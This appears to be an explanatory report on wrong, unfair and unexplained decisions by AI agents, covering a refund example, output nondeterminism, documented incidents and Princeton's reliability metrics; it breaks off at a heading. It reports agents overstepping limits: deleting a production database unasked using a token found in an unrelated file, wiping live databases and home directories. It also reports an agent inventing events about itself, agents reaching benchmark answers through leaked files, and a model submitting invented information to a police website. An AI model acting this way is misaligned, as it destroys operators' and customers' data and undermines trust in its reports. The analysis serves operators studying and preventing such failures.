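# Wrong, unfair and unexplained decisions by AI agents in operation, and how operators detect and correct them

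## What an agent does in operation, and what makes a decision wrong, unfair or unexplained

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are software functions that read or change real systems such as an order database, a payment service or a mailbox. A language model by itself only produces text, but once a company connects it to tools, some of that text triggers actions, such as moving money, changing a record or e-mailing a customer. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and answers for what it does. Besides the usual concerns about delegating work, operators face the problem that the same agent may act differently when given the same request twice, and often nobody can explain why afterwards.

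Programming is still the largest use of agents, accounting for nearly half of the 998,481 tool calls by users of Anthropic's Claude models studied in the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each account for a few per cent at most. The study counts calls, not deployments, so a coding agent that edits files all afternoon counts for far more than an agent that settles a refund in five calls. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade magazine article, reports that 9 per cent of respondents to a company survey use agents for service operations, 7 per cent for human resources and 5 per cent each for corporate finance and supply chains. In Salesforce's *State of Service*, 66 per cent of service organisations report using agents, up from 39 per cent in spring 2025. Salesforce sells agents and surveyed only organisations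 that do service work, which explains at least part of the gap between its 66 per cent and IDM's 9 per cent.

### One refund, step by step

*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) traces how an agent handles a case like a customer's request for a refund on order 4821. The example covers most of what a newcomer needs to know.

The scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. It combines the operator's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each available tool into one long text, which the model continues. Here the model continues it with a call to the tool `get_order_details`, giving the order number. The model has no direct access to the database, so the scaffold reads the call, executes it and adds the result to the text. The result shows that the order exists, that the customer has proved her identity, and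 that the return status is "not shipped", which means she still has the item.

The model uses the longer text to produce a second call, `check_return_policy`, and then a third, `issue_refund`, with the order number and the amount. A monitor in the scaffold compares the refund call with the facts so far. It blocks the payment because policy requires the return status "received", which those facts don't show. The agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

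This whole attempt, from the customer's message to the last action, is a run. The trace is the ordered record of the run, including instructions, tool calls, results and messages. A permission is something the scaffold allows the agent to do, such as reading any order or making payments below a certain sum. The call that the monitor stopped was an irreversible action, which is one the operator cannot fully undo. A shop can ask a customer to return a payment, but it cannot simply take the money back. In a sample of calls studied by Anthropic, Claude classed only 0.8 per cent as apparently irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. The share of runs that include an irreversible action could still be high, because a refund run consists almost entirely of reading and then ends in a single irreversible call.

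Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial that also uses a refund dispute as its running example, write the loop as

$$S_r \to Y_r \to A_r \to O_r \to S_{r+1}$$

Here $S_r$ is the state at round $r$: the customer's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved material such as the refund policy, the tools, and the condition of the outside world. The model generates a text $Y_r$ from this state. The scaffold parses the text into an action $A_r$, an outside system returns an observation $O_r$, and all of this goes into the next state.

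### Wrong, unfair, unexplained

An operator who objects to a refund decision may have any of three complaints. The action was wrong if it broke a rule or missed the goal of the task. It was unfair if the agent treated like cases differently, or if one group of customers fared worse without good reason. It was unexplained if nobody can say what led to it. A bad decision often draws all three complaints, so people understandably confuse them, but each can occur without the others, as some invented variations on order 4821 show.

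Suppose the agent has instructions to issue refunds but no tool for checking whether a returned item has arrived, a mismatch that Barke and Murali mention. If the agent refunds a customer who still has the item, the decision is wrong under the shop's policy. It is not unfair, because the agent refunds everyone in that position. Nor is it unexplained, because anyone can see how it happened by comparing the instructions with the list of tools.

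Suppose the policy also lets the agent accept returns up to a week late, at its discretion. Two customers are each three days late with the same article. The agent accepts the return from the one who writes polished English and refuses the one whose message is full of mistakes. Neither decision breaks a rule, and a supervisor who checked them separately would approve both, because the unfairness is visible only when they are compared. The cause may be easy to find, such as an instruction to favour customers who explain their situation clearly. A rule applied equally to everyone can also disadvantage a group. If the shop accepts damage claims only with a photo from its phone app, customers without a smartphone will have more claims rejected. Whether this is unfair depends on why the shop wants the photo, which can't be settled by inspecting the agent.

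A decision can be correct and fair but still unexplained. Suppose an agent refuses a refund to a customer whose item has not come back. The policy requires the refusal, and every other customer in the same position is also refused. But the operator kept only the final message, so he cannot tell whether the agent refused because the item was missing or because it misread the order date. This customer has lost nothing that the shop owed her, but the operator should still care about the reason, because the agent may misread the date in the same way for the next customer and refuse a refund even though the item has arrived.

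Some actions also look wrong but are not. Suppose an agent refunds an item that was never returned, and an auditor marks the refund as an error. The refund was correct if the manufacturer had recalled the item and told buyers to throw it away, and the agent had retrieved the recall notice two steps before it paid. Timing can also make a correct action look wrong. If the agent refuses a refund on Monday and the returned parcel arrives on Tuesday, an auditor who opens the order on Wednesday sees "received" next to a refusal. She has to judge the refusal by what the database contained on Monday. Barke and Murali therefore treat every observation in a trace as a fact that has a source and holds for a limited time.

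### Why the same request can lead to different actions

How far an agent gives the same outcome when somebody repeats the task is its consistency, and several quite different mechanisms reduce it.

One of them is deliberate. A language model produces its text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

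$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A component called the decoder then picks a token, usually by a random draw with these probabilities. The temperature, $T$, controls how evenly the formula spreads them. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy case in which the refund agent has four possible continuations, with scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating to a human, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. The agent therefore looks up the order in about 64 runs out of 100, and in about two it denies the request without looking up the order. Such denials fall to about one run in a thousand at $T=0.5$ and rise to about eight in a hundred at $T=2$. The scores are artificial, and a real tool name usually consists of several tokens, but a real model does the same arithmetic.

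Setting the temperature to zero makes the decoder take the highest-scoring token every time, which removes random sampling but not all variation in the output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which an open model received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and more differences appeared after that.

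The cause is rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and adding in a different order can slightly change the scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that is enough to swap their ranking. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report one such swap in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. On one hardware configuration, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 per cent, and on another, "have" led by 0.01 percentage points.

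Researchers disagree about what changes the order of addition. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads in the processor. Thinking Machines Lab objects that repeating the same multiplication on the same data a thousand times on one processor gives results identical to the last bit. It attributes the change instead to the load on the server, which handles many customers' requests together in batches and adds numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The lab's explanation looks right, at least for ordinary serving, because all thousand generated texts were identical when it substituted routines that keep the order fixed whatever the batch size. These routines are slower (42 seconds against 26 on a test workload), but serving software has begun to adopt them, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

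How much this matters to an operator is less clear. Yuan and colleagues tested one small model across twelve hardware and batch settings. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points on a small set of competition problems, but varied by only about one point on a larger mathematics set. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the numerical effect was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Server load should therefore seldom affect a refund that the policy plainly requires, though it may affect a borderline one.

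All this can happen even when conditions stay the same, but in operation they change. The provider may replace the model with a new version. A search through the policy documents may return a different paragraph, or the agent's memory may contain a note from an earlier conversation. A tool may time out, and the scaffold may then retry or take a fallback path. The same lookup may return a different order status an hour later. Hydari and Iqbal observe that many such cases are not really repeats of the same request, because the model received different text. Engineers can fix the seed, the starting number for the random draws, but this does not stop database records from changing.

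Small differences then grow, because each step's output becomes input to the next. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries differ by only a few tokens but select different lists of people. Errors carry forward in the same way. An agent that mistakes "delivered" for "returned" in its first step can then check the policy and compute the amount correctly, and still pay out money it should have kept.

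Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, with simulated tools that always gave the same reply to the same call. When two runs diverged, they first did so within the first two steps in 60 per cent of cases. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so there were often few later steps in which runs could diverge.

### Why ordinary software testing does not settle the matter

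Ordinary testing works best when the tester has the whole program and the program gives the same output for the same input. Agents make both conditions hard to meet. Barke and Murali describe an agent's "program" as scattered across prompts, tools, memories, policies and the scaffold's logic, some of which the agent may rewrite while it runs. Each piece can pass its own test while the combination fails. The refund instruction and the set of tools without a return status were each harmless on their own. A call to `issue_refund` with a genuine order number and a permissible amount is also well formed, and it is wrong only because it comes before the return has arrived.

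Even repeated tests can miss an occasional failure. In the toy case above, the agent refuses without looking in about 2 per cent of runs. A tester who ran it fifty times would still have a 38 per cent chance of never seeing that refusal. Over ten thousand requests in operation, it would occur nearly two hundred times.

Choosing what a test should compare is also hard. Yagubyan's agents gave word-for-word identical final answers in fewer than 5 per cent of comparisons, even where the tool calls followed the same sequence, so a test that expects a particular text will fail even when the agent has acted correctly. He recommends testing the tool calls instead, and reports that variation in their arguments did not predict failure. That result should not reassure anyone who issues refunds, because the arguments in his tasks varied in things like search terms, date formats and the wording of messages,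 whereas one of the arguments in `issue_refund` is the amount.

Some criteria also require judgement, such as whether an article counts as damaged. A program cannot look this up, and if a second model makes the judgement, a failed test may be that model's mistake.

Operators can still test the payment limit, the parser and the tools like any other software, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend seeded runs to find out whether a new prompt or model version caused a change in behaviour. Barke and Murali do not ask for determinism. Engineers have long built dependable software from components with unpredictable timing by restricting what those components may do. Determinism also would not make an agent's decisions correct. The agent that cannot see whether an item has been returned will wrongly pay for it every time, and will still pass a test that checks only for repeatability.

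## How agents came to take wrong actions: documented incidents step by step

On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customers. The loss is unusually well documented because both the company's founder and its hosting provider, Railway, published accounts of it. They agree on which command deleted the database, but differ on what made the deletion possible and what happened to the backups.

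### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

The first account came from the founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane writes that the agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had a routine task in staging, a copy of a system where developers try out changes before they reach production, the live system that customers use. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not the one the system expected. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

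To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says he did not know it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway one request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of the production volume, and Railway's system carried it out.

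The written rules for Crane's agent should have prevented this. When he asked it to explain, it cited a rule against guessing and another, from Cursor's standing instructions, against "destructive/irreversible git commands" that the user has not requested. Git is a program for tracking versions of code. The agent made the deletion through a request to a hosting company, so the second rule did not literally cover it, though the rule was plainly meant to prevent this kind of action.

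Crane presents the agent's reply as a confession. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, points out that Crane's account is not wholly reliable because it relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. This matters most for the agent's claim that it thought the volume was a staging volume, which no other evidence supports. Abdelwahab, writing from Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume.

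He also explains that a person who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same command through the API, the interface for software, deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway had built the API for deployment scripts, which send only the commands that an engineer wrote into them. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive wrote in response that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that the company had tests for it.

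Crane and Railway contradict each other about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token carries full administrator rights. Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to a workspace, a project or a single environment, and says that this one had the widest access available, though he concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Narrower tokens evidently existed, but Crane is still partly right, because these restrictions limit where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions none on which commands it can send. A token for staging alone would presumably have failed against the production volume, but one for managing production domains might still have deleted it.

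They also differ on the backups. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself and warned in its documentation that wiping the volume deletes them. Crane concluded that they were gone and restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and e-mails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

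Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes a 27 April post by Crane saying that Railway had recovered the data, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all of it back. He writes that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" in the interface, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but he does not say which of these the staff used. Some press reports missed the recovery, including Kamel's (2026) *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds*, which on 28 April still described the backups as purged. The data loss was therefore temporary, though the rental firms had already lost a weekend's normal business. PocketOS needed Railway's help because the newest backup that Crane could restore himself was three months old.

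### A live database mistaken for a scratch copy, July 2026

The next case is smaller and less well attested. A developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped his database within ten minutes. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest retelling. The developer was reworking some pages of a personal website. He connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase, and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure on its own.

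The damage came from `prisma migrate diff`, a harmless-sounding command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The Prisma tool manages that structure through migrations, scripts that each record one change. To find out what the migrations would produce, Prisma empties a scratch database, called the shadow database, and rebuilds it by replaying them from the start. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations.

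All 22 tables lost their contents. They held nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and the site's users and reviews. Two of the tables no longer existed, because the old migrations did not include them. A few minutes later the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, and then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. He recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild the site and put the content back.

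Prisma worked as designed. The command does not contain the word "delete", so a developer asked to approve it could easily have mistaken it for a read-only comparison.

All of this comes from one pseudonymous post. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* lists three reports, but they are the post itself and two write-ups of it. One write-up dates the event to early August, which cannot be right because Antipov published the post on 30 July. The technical account is believable because it matches what Prisma does with a shadow database, but there is no second witness comparable to Railway.

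### The Swedish television season, October 2026

In October the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported a larger loss. According to its anonymous sources, the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server holding the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, and the agent had deleted the season. Tom's Hardware covered the story on 15 October in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but the article also reports that the broadcaster, TV4, had blamed "the human factor".

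TV4 changed its statements over the course of a day. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the channel first confirmed a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about any AI. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had acted on its own, that most production companies now use AI, and that the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff. Her statement did not rule out an AI tool working under human supervision. At about three in the afternoon, TV4 announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, not AI. Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.

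Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, treats TV4's finding as settling the matter. This may be premature, since TV4 commissioned the show and would prefer a mundane explanation. Still, a named executive and an investigation outweigh anonymous sources who have produced no trace or log. The season does not belong on a list of documented agent failures unless better evidence appears. All sides accept that the edit is gone and the raw footage survives. The premiere, planned for 22 November, has moved to 2027 because the backup failed, and this would have happened whether a person or an agent deleted the files.

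### From obstacle to damage

Five factors led to the loss at PocketOS. The agent met an obstacle, made an assumption without checking it, had more access than the task required, and took an action it could not undo, and Crane had no recent backup of his own. Removing almost any one of these factors would have prevented the weekend's disruption. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so he could have cancelled it if the dashboard's 48-hour delay had applied.

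An agent that cannot complete its task by the expected route may look for another. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* cites a warning by Anthropic that models given impossible tasks may adopt unintended strategies to reach their goals. In July 2026, during test tasks, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information about an unsolved murder to an American police website. Agents can also take wrong actions without meeting an obstacle. The Supabase agent, which had a repair to make, passed the wrong address to an ordinary command, and nothing in the developer's account suggests that anything had blocked it.

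Unchecked assumptions recur more reliably, and the agent tends to treat something valuable as disposable. By its own account, the PocketOS agent mistook a production volume for a staging volume. The Supabase agent gave Prisma a live database where it should have supplied a scratch copy. OpenAI's programming agent Codex deleted users' files while running the model GPT-5.6. According to a statement by Thibault Sottiaux quoted in Willison (2026), the model would try to redirect `$HOME`, which specifies where a user's personal files are, to a temporary directory, then delete the real personal directory by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the agent similarly mistook a home directory for a temporary backup.

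Such mistakes are easy to make because the text the model receives often does not show the difference. A volume identifier looks the same whether the disk holds test data or a company's bookings. The agent could have checked with Railway, in a single call, which environment the volume belonged to, but an agent can skip such checks many times without consequence.

The agents in all of these cases had excess permissions, but they got them in different ways. The Supabase developer granted access to the live database on purpose. Sottiaux says the Codex deletions most commonly occurred when users had switched on full access and turned off the sandbox, a closed area that keeps a program away from other files. Crane never meant to give his agent any access to production. By his account, the only decision was to leave a token in a file, although Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code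 now with agentic AI* attributes the PocketOS loss partly to a decision to give the agent production access. Accidental access of this kind is more worrying for operators than a reckless grant, because an agent that can read files effectively has every permission granted by the credentials in them.

### Was the infrastructure at fault, or the model?

Crane blames both vendors, but he calls Railway's failures arguably worse than Cursor's because they are built into the platform and affect every customer. There is a good argument for this view, since Railway's API would have carried out the same deletion just as fast for a tired engineer who pasted the wrong identifier. The written rules could only influence what the model generated, whereas a delay in the API works regardless of the model's output. Railway in effect accepted part of this argument. It now holds all deletions for 48 hours, including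 those made through the API, and also delays the deletion of backups. Antipov reaches a similar verdict on the Supabase case, where the agent could run dangerous commands on a live system with no isolation and no manual approval.

Abdelwahab puts more weight on the agent. He writes that nobody told it to delete a database and that it acted on its own interpretation of the task. A person who typed such a command would know why, and would know that production and staging are different even where the API treats them alike. He is describing a careful person, but his argument covers the agent's part in the loss, which the infrastructure argument leaves out. The token had been in its file before that Friday, and the API had long accepted such commands without delay. Neither caused a loss until an agent with a problem in staging searched for a credential, took one meant for another purpose and used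 it for a deletion nobody had requested. An engineer who did the same would face questions about his judgement, however badly the hosting company had designed its API.

The agent's behaviour led to the attempted deletion, and the infrastructure explains why one attempt was enough to stop a business for a weekend. The evidence against the infrastructure is very strong, because Railway itself describes the missing delay and has removed the defect. It is clear what the agent did, but not why. The infrastructure matters more to operators in practice, because they can check before an incident whether a token works on production, but they cannot check in the same way that a model will never guess.

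Both parties have an interest in their version. Crane had consulted lawyers by the time he published, and Railway's post recommends services that it sells for agents. Neither party says much about PocketOS's part in the incident. PocketOS relied on backups that, according to Railway's documentation, would be deleted with the volume. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* (sungkhum), a thread on Railway's forum, one user wrote that anyone who does not keep a production key in a random file should be fine. That is too reassuring, since Crane did not know the key could affect storage, although he had chosen to keep it in such a file.

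### Slow losses: Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the best-known example of an agent simply being bad at its job, which none of the steps at PocketOS shows. In this experiment with the testing company Andon Labs, a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the chat service Slack, while people did the physical work. Its instructions were to make a profit, but it lost money.

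The agent lost the money a little at a time. When a customer offered 100 dollars for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, the agent said it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without looking up the cost. It kept selling a cola for three dollars beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, even after a customer pointed this out. Employees persuaded it to give out discount codes and free goods. One of them asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 per cent off when they made up nearly all its customers. The agent agreed that this was a problem and announced an end to the codes, but it was offering discounts again within days.

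The agent also got facts about itself wrong. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. At the end of March it referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee whom it had invented, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it sent alarmed e-mails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded a meeting with that team that never took place, in which it had supposedly learned that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that it went back to normal. Anthropic could not explain why the episode began or how it ended.

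Narrower permissions would not have prevented most of this, because a shopkeeper has to be able to set prices and grant discounts. No single discount was large enough to alarm anyone, and reversing any one action would not have fixed the problem. An auditor reviewing the sales one by one might have approved many of them, and would have noticed the problem only in the monthly balance.

In a second phase, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better research tools and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. A new procedure required the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them, and a second agent acted as chief executive. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic attributes much of this improvement to the procedure and little to the chief executive, which approved requests for lenient treatment about eight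 times as often as it refused them. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds and store credits rose.

Anthropic changed both the model and the set-up, so the experiment cannot establish that the set-up matters more, although the result looks like support for that view. Comparing the old and new models under the same procedure would have been more informative. Some of the bad judgement persisted after both changes. The agent was ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price, which a 1958 American law forbids, and it offered an employee a security job at less than California's minimum wage. In both cases a person stepped in with knowledge that the agent had not looked up.

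### What incident reports cannot show

Such stories don't establish that agents destroy data often, or that newer models do so more than older ones. The Reddit developer suggested the latter, complaining that weaker models had never wiped his database. But he was describing one project, and the difference may be due as much to the access he gave each model as to the models themselves.

Incident reports cannot be used to calculate how often agents take wrong actions, because they give neither the total number of wrong actions nor the total number of actions. They come from people who lost something and chose to publish it. An agent that mistakenly deletes an empty test volume does not make the news, even if it made the same error as the agent at PocketOS. Companies that restore their data have little reason to tell anyone. Slow losses are probably the least visible, since an operator may never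 notice that an agent grants too many discounts.

Counting articles also overstates some events. The three reports in the Supabase entry are based on one post, and the many articles about the Swedish season, which may not have involved an agent, are based on one newspaper's anonymous sources.

Vendors know more, but what they publish is hard to use. Sottiaux mentions "a handful of reports" of deleted files, which is OpenAI's own count of its product's failures. The count covers complaints that reached the company and is given without the number of runs in which the agent had full access. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the deletions point to a serious defect, such as ten in ten thousand runs, or a rare accident, such as ten in ten million. The AI Incident Database's entry on these deletions links to a separate report that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted a production database in the same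 month. Whether to count the two together depends on whether the count is of a particular bug or of all unwanted deletions.

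## How reliability is measured, and what the measurements show

Unlike incident reports, tests can show how often an agent fails. Most tests report only the average success rate, or accuracy, which is the share of runs in which the agent completed its task. An operator deciding which work to give an agent also needs to know which tasks it fails, whether it fails them every time, and how much damage a failure does.

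### Two agents that both succeed 80 per cent of the time

Suppose a shop tests two agents on ten kinds of refund request, repeating each many times, and both agents succeed in 80 per cent of runs. Agent A always handles eight kinds correctly and always gets the other two wrong, such as orders paid partly with a gift card and orders from abroad. Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of success on every kind.

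The shop can work with agent A because it will soon find the two kinds of request that fail, give them to its staff and leave the rest to the agent. It can't divide the work this way with agent B, because any request may fail, including one that succeeded yesterday. Because agent B is inconsistent, it may also treat customers unequally by giving different answers to two who have the same claim.

Outcome consistency puts a number on this difference:

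$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \cdots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, and $p_1$ to $p_T$ are the shares of runs that succeeded on each task. A task scores 1 if its runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. Agent A scores $(2\cdot 1-1)^2 = 1$ on the eight tasks it can do and $(2\cdot 0-1)^2 = 1$ on the two it can't, so its average is 1. Agent B scores $(2\cdot 0.8-1)^2 = 0.36$ on every task.

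The two agents can also be compared by how often five runs of the same task all succeed. Averaged over the tasks, this is still 0.80 for agent A, but for agent B it is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33. Researchers call this measure pass^k, where $k$ is the number of runs. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds, on which agent B does far better than agent A (0.9997 against 0.80 for five runs). A programmer who can generate five solutions and keep the one that works would rightly prefer agent B. A shop can't choose among runs this way, because it pays out on the first one.

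### Twelve metrics in four groups

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes outcome consistency in a broader scheme for measuring reliability. The scheme has four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The Princeton University group based them on how engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields judge their systems. The dimensions are divided into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

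Outcome consistency is one of four consistency metrics. Two others compare the actions an agent takes in different runs of the same task. One is based only on how often each type of action occurs. The other also takes order into account, by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent looks up the purchase, checks the policy and pays in one run, but checks the policy before looking up the purchase in the next. The runs match perfectly on types of action but score only 0.33 on order, because two of the three steps have to change. The fourth metric, resource consistency, falls as cost, time and the number of calls vary more between runs.

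Robustness is a ratio of two success rates:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{0}},\,1\right)$$

$\text{Acc}_0$ is accuracy under normal conditions, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}$ is accuracy after the tester makes the conditions harder. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 68 per cent scores 0.85. The three robustness metrics use the same formula for three kinds of change: tools that fail, data in a different format, and reworded instructions.

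Predictability depends on the confidence that the agent states after a run. Let $c_i$ be that confidence, from 0 to 1, and let $y_i$ be 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. To measure calibration, the tester sorts the runs into bins by stated confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin, $\bar c_b$, with the actual success rate, $\bar y_b$:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b - \bar c_b\rvert$$

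The calibration error is the sum of the gaps between stated confidence and success rate in each bin, with each gap weighted by the bin's share of the runs, $n_b/N$. An agent that states 90 per cent confidence on every run and succeeds 55 per cent of the time has an error of 0.35.

Confidence separation, which the paper calls discrimination, is the share of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence:

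$$P_{\text{sep}} = \frac{\text{pairs with } c_{\text{success}} > c_{\text{failure}}}{n_{\text{success}}\cdot n_{\text{failure}}}$$

Princeton's *Methodology* page adds that ties count as half, so an agent whose confidence contains no information scores 0.5. The Brier score combines both properties in one figure, based on the squared gap between confidence and outcome:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

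One of these figures alone is not enough to judge an agent's confidence. Suppose an agent solves eight tasks out of ten and reports 80 per cent confidence on all of them. Its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.84, but its confidence separation is only 0.5, because its confidence is the same on the successes and the failures. A second agent also solves eight, but reports 90 per cent confidence on the successes and 20 per cent on the failures. Its calibration is slightly worse, at 0.88, but its confidence separation is 1 and its Brier score is 0.98. An operator who wants to refer doubtful cases to a person needs the second agent, because its low confidence identifies the two failures.

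Safety has a narrow meaning here: how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm this does. Compliance is the share of cases without a violation. For each case with a violation, a second language model acting as judge grades the worst one as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score follows the usual formula for risk:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - P(\text{violation})\times E[\text{severity}\mid\text{violation}]$$

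The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability (represented by the Brier score) and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1 per cent. They want operators to treat any fall in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

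This is sensible, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. By the formula above, their catastrophic agent scores 0.99. The severity scale is also very short, so a deleted production database can count for at most four times as much as a trivial slip. That understates the harm to customers in a case like PocketOS. An operator should therefore read the individual violations as well as the score.

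The equal weights have drawn criticism too. A review on PREreview, a platform for comments on preprints, points out that a financial firm cares far more about harm than about varying costs, and that the paper gives no procedure for choosing other weights. It also raises the possibility that some metrics overlap, which would make the overall score count the same property twice.

### How the Princeton group ran the tests

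The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two existing benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known solutions. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer. In τ-bench, which is closer to the refund desk, the agent works in an airline's customer service, where a simulated customer wants to change a booking, cancel a flight or get money back. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state.

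An earlier study by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving 26 usable. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Removing the 24 tasks markedly improved measured calibration, because an agent that is confident of a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

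GAIA also needed repairs. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard that accompanies the paper, lists three ways agents could find the answers instead of working them out. One was a file in the agent's working directory, and another was a public copy of the benchmark on the web, which agents had visited in many cases. The group blocked these routes for the final version.

The protocol calls for five runs per task. It sets the temperature to zero to remove random sampling, but users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, so those runs still include random sampling. Web pages can also change between runs on GAIA, and the simulated customer on τ-bench is a language model that may phrase a reply differently. Some of the measured inconsistency may therefore come from the test environment rather than the agent.

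For the rewording test, the model GPT-4o reworded each task five times in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. The rewordings were supposed to keep the meaning exactly, but one of the published examples gives away a step of the solution. The original asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and the rewording mentions Paris.

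To test changes of format, the group renamed fields and altered dates and times, so that a departure at "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

To test how the agent handled faults, software interfered with 20 per cent of tool calls, mostly by simulating timeouts, server errors and refusals due to too many requests. The test was probably milder than that figure suggests, because in the published pseudocode the same software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of recovery in turn. All three retries fail about one time in ten, so if the experiment followed the pseudocode, the agent received an error on roughly 2 per cent of its calls.

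### What the scores show

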